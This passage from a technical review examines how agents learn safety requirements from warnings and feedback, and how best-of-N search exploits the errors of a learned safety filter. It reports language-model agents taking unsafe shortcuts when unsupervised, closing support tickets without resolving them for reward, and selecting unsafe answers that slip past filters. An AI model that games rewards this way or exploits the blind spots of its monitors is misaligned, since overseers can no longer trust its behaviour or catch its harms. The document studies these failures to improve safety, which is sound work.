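The poor returns in the last column probably come from the coarser labels. When Chirra and colleagues labelled every step of the Goal task in their own tests, their method earned 94% as much as an agent that knew the true cost. In this comparison, which used labels for longer segments, it earned only a quarter as much. The budgets also differed, so segment length may not explain all of the gap.

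Li and colleagues assume that people never make mistakes in their comparisons or labels, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Rules written from danger warnings

The methods described so far need hundreds or thousands of recordings. Gallego's method, EPO-Safe, needed only nine episodes per run in the gridworlds, because its agent is a language model with considerable prior knowledge of boxes, walls and buttons. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores everything the agent learns in a short list of written rules, which starts as "Navigate to the target efficiently."

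Each round of the method has these steps:

1. The model reads the current rules and a description of the environment, and writes a complete plan of actions. It does this for three episodes.
2. A simulator carries out each plan and records the visible reward.
3. A warning source marks each step that was dangerous, without giving a reason or a degree.
4. The model reads the plans, rewards and warnings, forms hypotheses about what caused the warnings, and writes a new list of at most ten rules.

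The description covers how the environment works but not safety. The model's judgement replaces an optimisation algorithm. The experiment ends after three rounds.

In the box world, the first new rules described the box as "directionally hazardous", dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. This fits what happened, and the agent began to take the detour. Gallego calls this correct safety reasoning, but the rules don't mention corners or whether the box can be moved back. If there were a corner to the east of the box, an agent following these rules would push the box into it. The rules for Off Switch likewise describe the button as a hazard, when the designer's concern is that people should be able to interrupt the agent. A designer can notice these problems by reading the rules, which is an advantage of having them in writing.

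#### Warnings compared with reward alone

Gallego tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with three runs of each method. The table gives the median hidden performance in the last round. In the reward-only version, the model revises its rules without receiving warnings, and in the fixed version, it keeps the initial instruction.

| Environment | Claude: warnings | Reward only | Fixed | Gemini: warnings | Reward only | Fixed |
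|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box world | 43 | 35 | 38 | 43 | 35 | 35 |
| Off Switch | 42 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent Supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 | 41 | 41 | 17 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Whisky & Gold | 44 | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

The warnings made the clearest difference in the box world, where both models learned the detour only when warned. But one of Claude's three runs still jammed the box in every episode of the last round. In Whisky & Gold, reward alone was enough, because drinking the whisky also ruins the visible score. In Boat Race, both models sailed the right way from the start.

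For Absent Supervisor, Gallego's text reports a hidden performance of 41 with both models, but his table gives a median of 25 for Claude, with runs ranging from 17 to 41. One logged run reached 41, so the text may describe that run.

The table also gives Claude a median of zero warnings in this environment, despite a score of 25. Zero warnings does not mean that Claude behaved safely, because a step triggers a warning only if its hidden reward is lower than its visible one. When the supervisor is present, the shortcut loses 30 points on both scores, so the agent gets no warning for taking it. If every episode followed one of the two standard routes, only one combination fits the figures. Claude took the shortcut in five of the nine final episodes and got a warning in only one of those five.

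Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. In his most striking example, Boat Race, one run of Claude went from the best policy to sailing the wrong way in two rounds. But its visible reward also fell, from 10 to 0 to −5. An agent exploiting the reward would have gained points, so this looks more like a failed experiment.

Another problem with the comparison is that the reward-only version receives the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, even if it has just done something dangerous. The instructions then ask it which episodes triggered warnings. The model therefore gets false information about safety, rather than just no information. A fairer test would leave out both the message and the question.

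Gallego also turned the five environments into office tasks. In one, an agent handles ten support tickets and earns 1 visible point for resolving a ticket or 3 for closing it without resolving it, which also loses a hidden point. Both models closed all ten tickets with the fixed instruction and resolved all ten with warnings. With warnings, neither model triggered one in the last round of any office task. When reflecting on reward alone, Gemini still closed every ticket, but both models became safe in two of the other tasks, where the unsafe choice also lowered the visible reward. The results support a narrower conclusion than Gallego's: reflecting on reward can fix problems that show in the reward, but warnings are needed for the rest.

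Warnings for each step contain as much information as the labels for single actions discussed above. Gallego also tried reporting only the number of warnings in each episode. In the three gridworlds for which he lists results, the agent still ended up triggering no warnings, though this sometimes took one round longer than with warnings for each step.

#### False alarms

Real warning systems make mistakes, so Gallego gave each safe step a 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of triggering a false warning, and told Claude that warnings might be unreliable. At 50%, hidden performance was on average only 15% lower than without false warnings.

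This average conceals two failures. In the box world, hidden performance fell from 43 to 35, the score for jamming the box, once the rate reached 10%, though Gallego describes the policy as partially safe. In Absent Supervisor, it fell from 41 to 17, the score for taking the shortcut, at a rate of 20%. In both cases the agent did no better than an agent without warnings. In Boat Race, the agent failed only at 5%, where it sailed the wrong way, and recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model while many lead it to treat warnings as unreliable, but with so few runs the pattern may be chance.

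The other two environments were unaffected at every rate. Whisky & Gold is weak evidence, since the agent can learn to avoid the whisky from reward alone. Off Switch is therefore the best evidence that the model can filter out false alarms.

One rule Claude wrote treats an action as dangerous only if it triggers warnings in at least two episodes. With three episodes per round, this rule mislabels a safe action 2.8% of the time if the false-alarm rate is 10%, and half the time if the rate is 50%. More episodes would help even at the 50% rate, because a safe action's share of warnings would settle near 50%, while a dangerous action would trigger a warning every time.

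Gallego did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse. Their effect depends largely on whether the misses are random. If a source misses each jam independently with a probability of 50%, it has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one of three jams. But a source that never recognises a jammed box as a problem will miss every jam, however many episodes the agent plays.

#### Does the warning source already know the requirement?

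Gallego raises an objection to his own method. Someone has to build the warning source, which in his experiments is computed from hidden performance, and a designer who can build it could apparently just write down the requirement.

He replies that recognising danger is easier than stating a rule. The warning source only has to give a yes or no for each step, while a rule has to cover causes, priorities and what to do instead. A reviewer may see that a particular push was dangerous without being able to explain how the danger depends on the direction of the push.

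The reply is convincing for requirements that people recognise on sight. The owner of the rug can point to the dirt without knowing anything about the robot's routes. It is less convincing for a jammed box, which looks harmless until somebody needs to move it. A reviewer who has never thought about that won't give a warning, so the method can learn rules only for dangers that reviewers already sense, even if vaguely.

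The experiments don't test the reply. A program produced the warnings, and in the box world it needed only the explicit penalty that Leike and colleagues had already written to do so. Chirra and colleagues also used scripts with access to the true cost, as did Low and Kumar. To test whether recognizing violations is easier than writing a rule against them, one could show recordings to people who don't know the hidden requirement, and compare the rules learned from their warnings with the rules they write themselves.

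### Searching for the filter's mistakes

Any cost function learned from feedback will contain some errors, and an agent that searches for high reward may find them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this problem in a common method for choosing a language model's answer. The system generates N answers to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer that a learned reward model scores highest. They define safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

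The same analysis applies to a robot that samples N complete plans from a fixed policy. Suppose that 1% of its plans jam the box but get past the filter. These plans save two steps, so they score higher than any safe plan. The robot will choose one whenever its sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ:

| Plans sampled | Chance of choosing an unsafe plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
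| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of search changes.

In general, some safe plans may score higher than some unsafe ones. Let A(t) be the probability that a sampled plan is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for unsafe plans. The chance of safety hacking is then at least

(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ

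for every t. This is the probability that the sample contains no accepted safe plan above t but at least one accepted unsafe plan.

**Theorem.** If one can choose a threshold t for each N so that N × A(t) goes to zero and N × B(t) goes to infinity, the probability of safety hacking goes to one as N grows.

The condition means that unsafe plans dominate among the very highest scores, however rare they are overall. Wachi and colleagues give a case in which the filter and the reward model both have average errors close to zero, yet the system almost always returns an unsafe answer if N is large enough. If one sampled answer in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores highest, the system has a 99% chance of returning an unsafe answer after about 46,000 samples. A designer can't rule out this failure by measuring the filter's average accuracy.

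An omitted safety requirement makes the condition more likely to hold. A requirement matters only if breaking it increases the visible reward, so the unsafe plans that go undetected tend to have high scores. Wachi and colleagues also ran experiments with language models and found that safety hacking increased with N, mainly because unsafe answers became more likely to outrank every safe one.

#### Limiting how selective the system is

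The remedy they propose is to keep the final choice close to a random draw from the accepted answers. Let κ be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, and let χ² be the distance between the system's choices and such a random draw, the same measure that Laidlaw and colleagues use to keep an agent near a trusted policy. Then

chance of safety hacking ≤ κ + √(χ² × κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and χ² = 1, the chance is at most 11%, however many answers the system samples. With χ² = 0, the reward model has no effect and the chance is κ.

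The constrained pessimistic sampling algorithm first limits the reward scores to a fixed range. It then chooses an answer at random, favoring high scores but applying a penalty of (β/2)χ² for being selective. Suppose 99% of accepted answers are safe with a score of 0, and 1% are unsafe with a score of 1. With many samples, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is about 2% if β is 1, 11% if β is 0.1, and 100% if β is 0.01. The designer therefore has to choose β well, and a large β gives up much of the benefit of choosing the highest-scoring answer.

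This method limits how much the search amplifies the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove them. It can also be less safe than picking the best of 100 answers. If the safe answers in the example had the higher score, picking the best of 100 would almost never return an unsafe one, while the algorithm with β = 10 would still do so 0.9% of the time.

To reduce κ itself, the designer needs a better filter, and labeling the plans the system actually chooses helps to build one. In the example with 100 sampled plans, a reviewer will find roughly one jammed box in every hundred accepted plans checked at random, but 63 in every hundred plans the robot selects.
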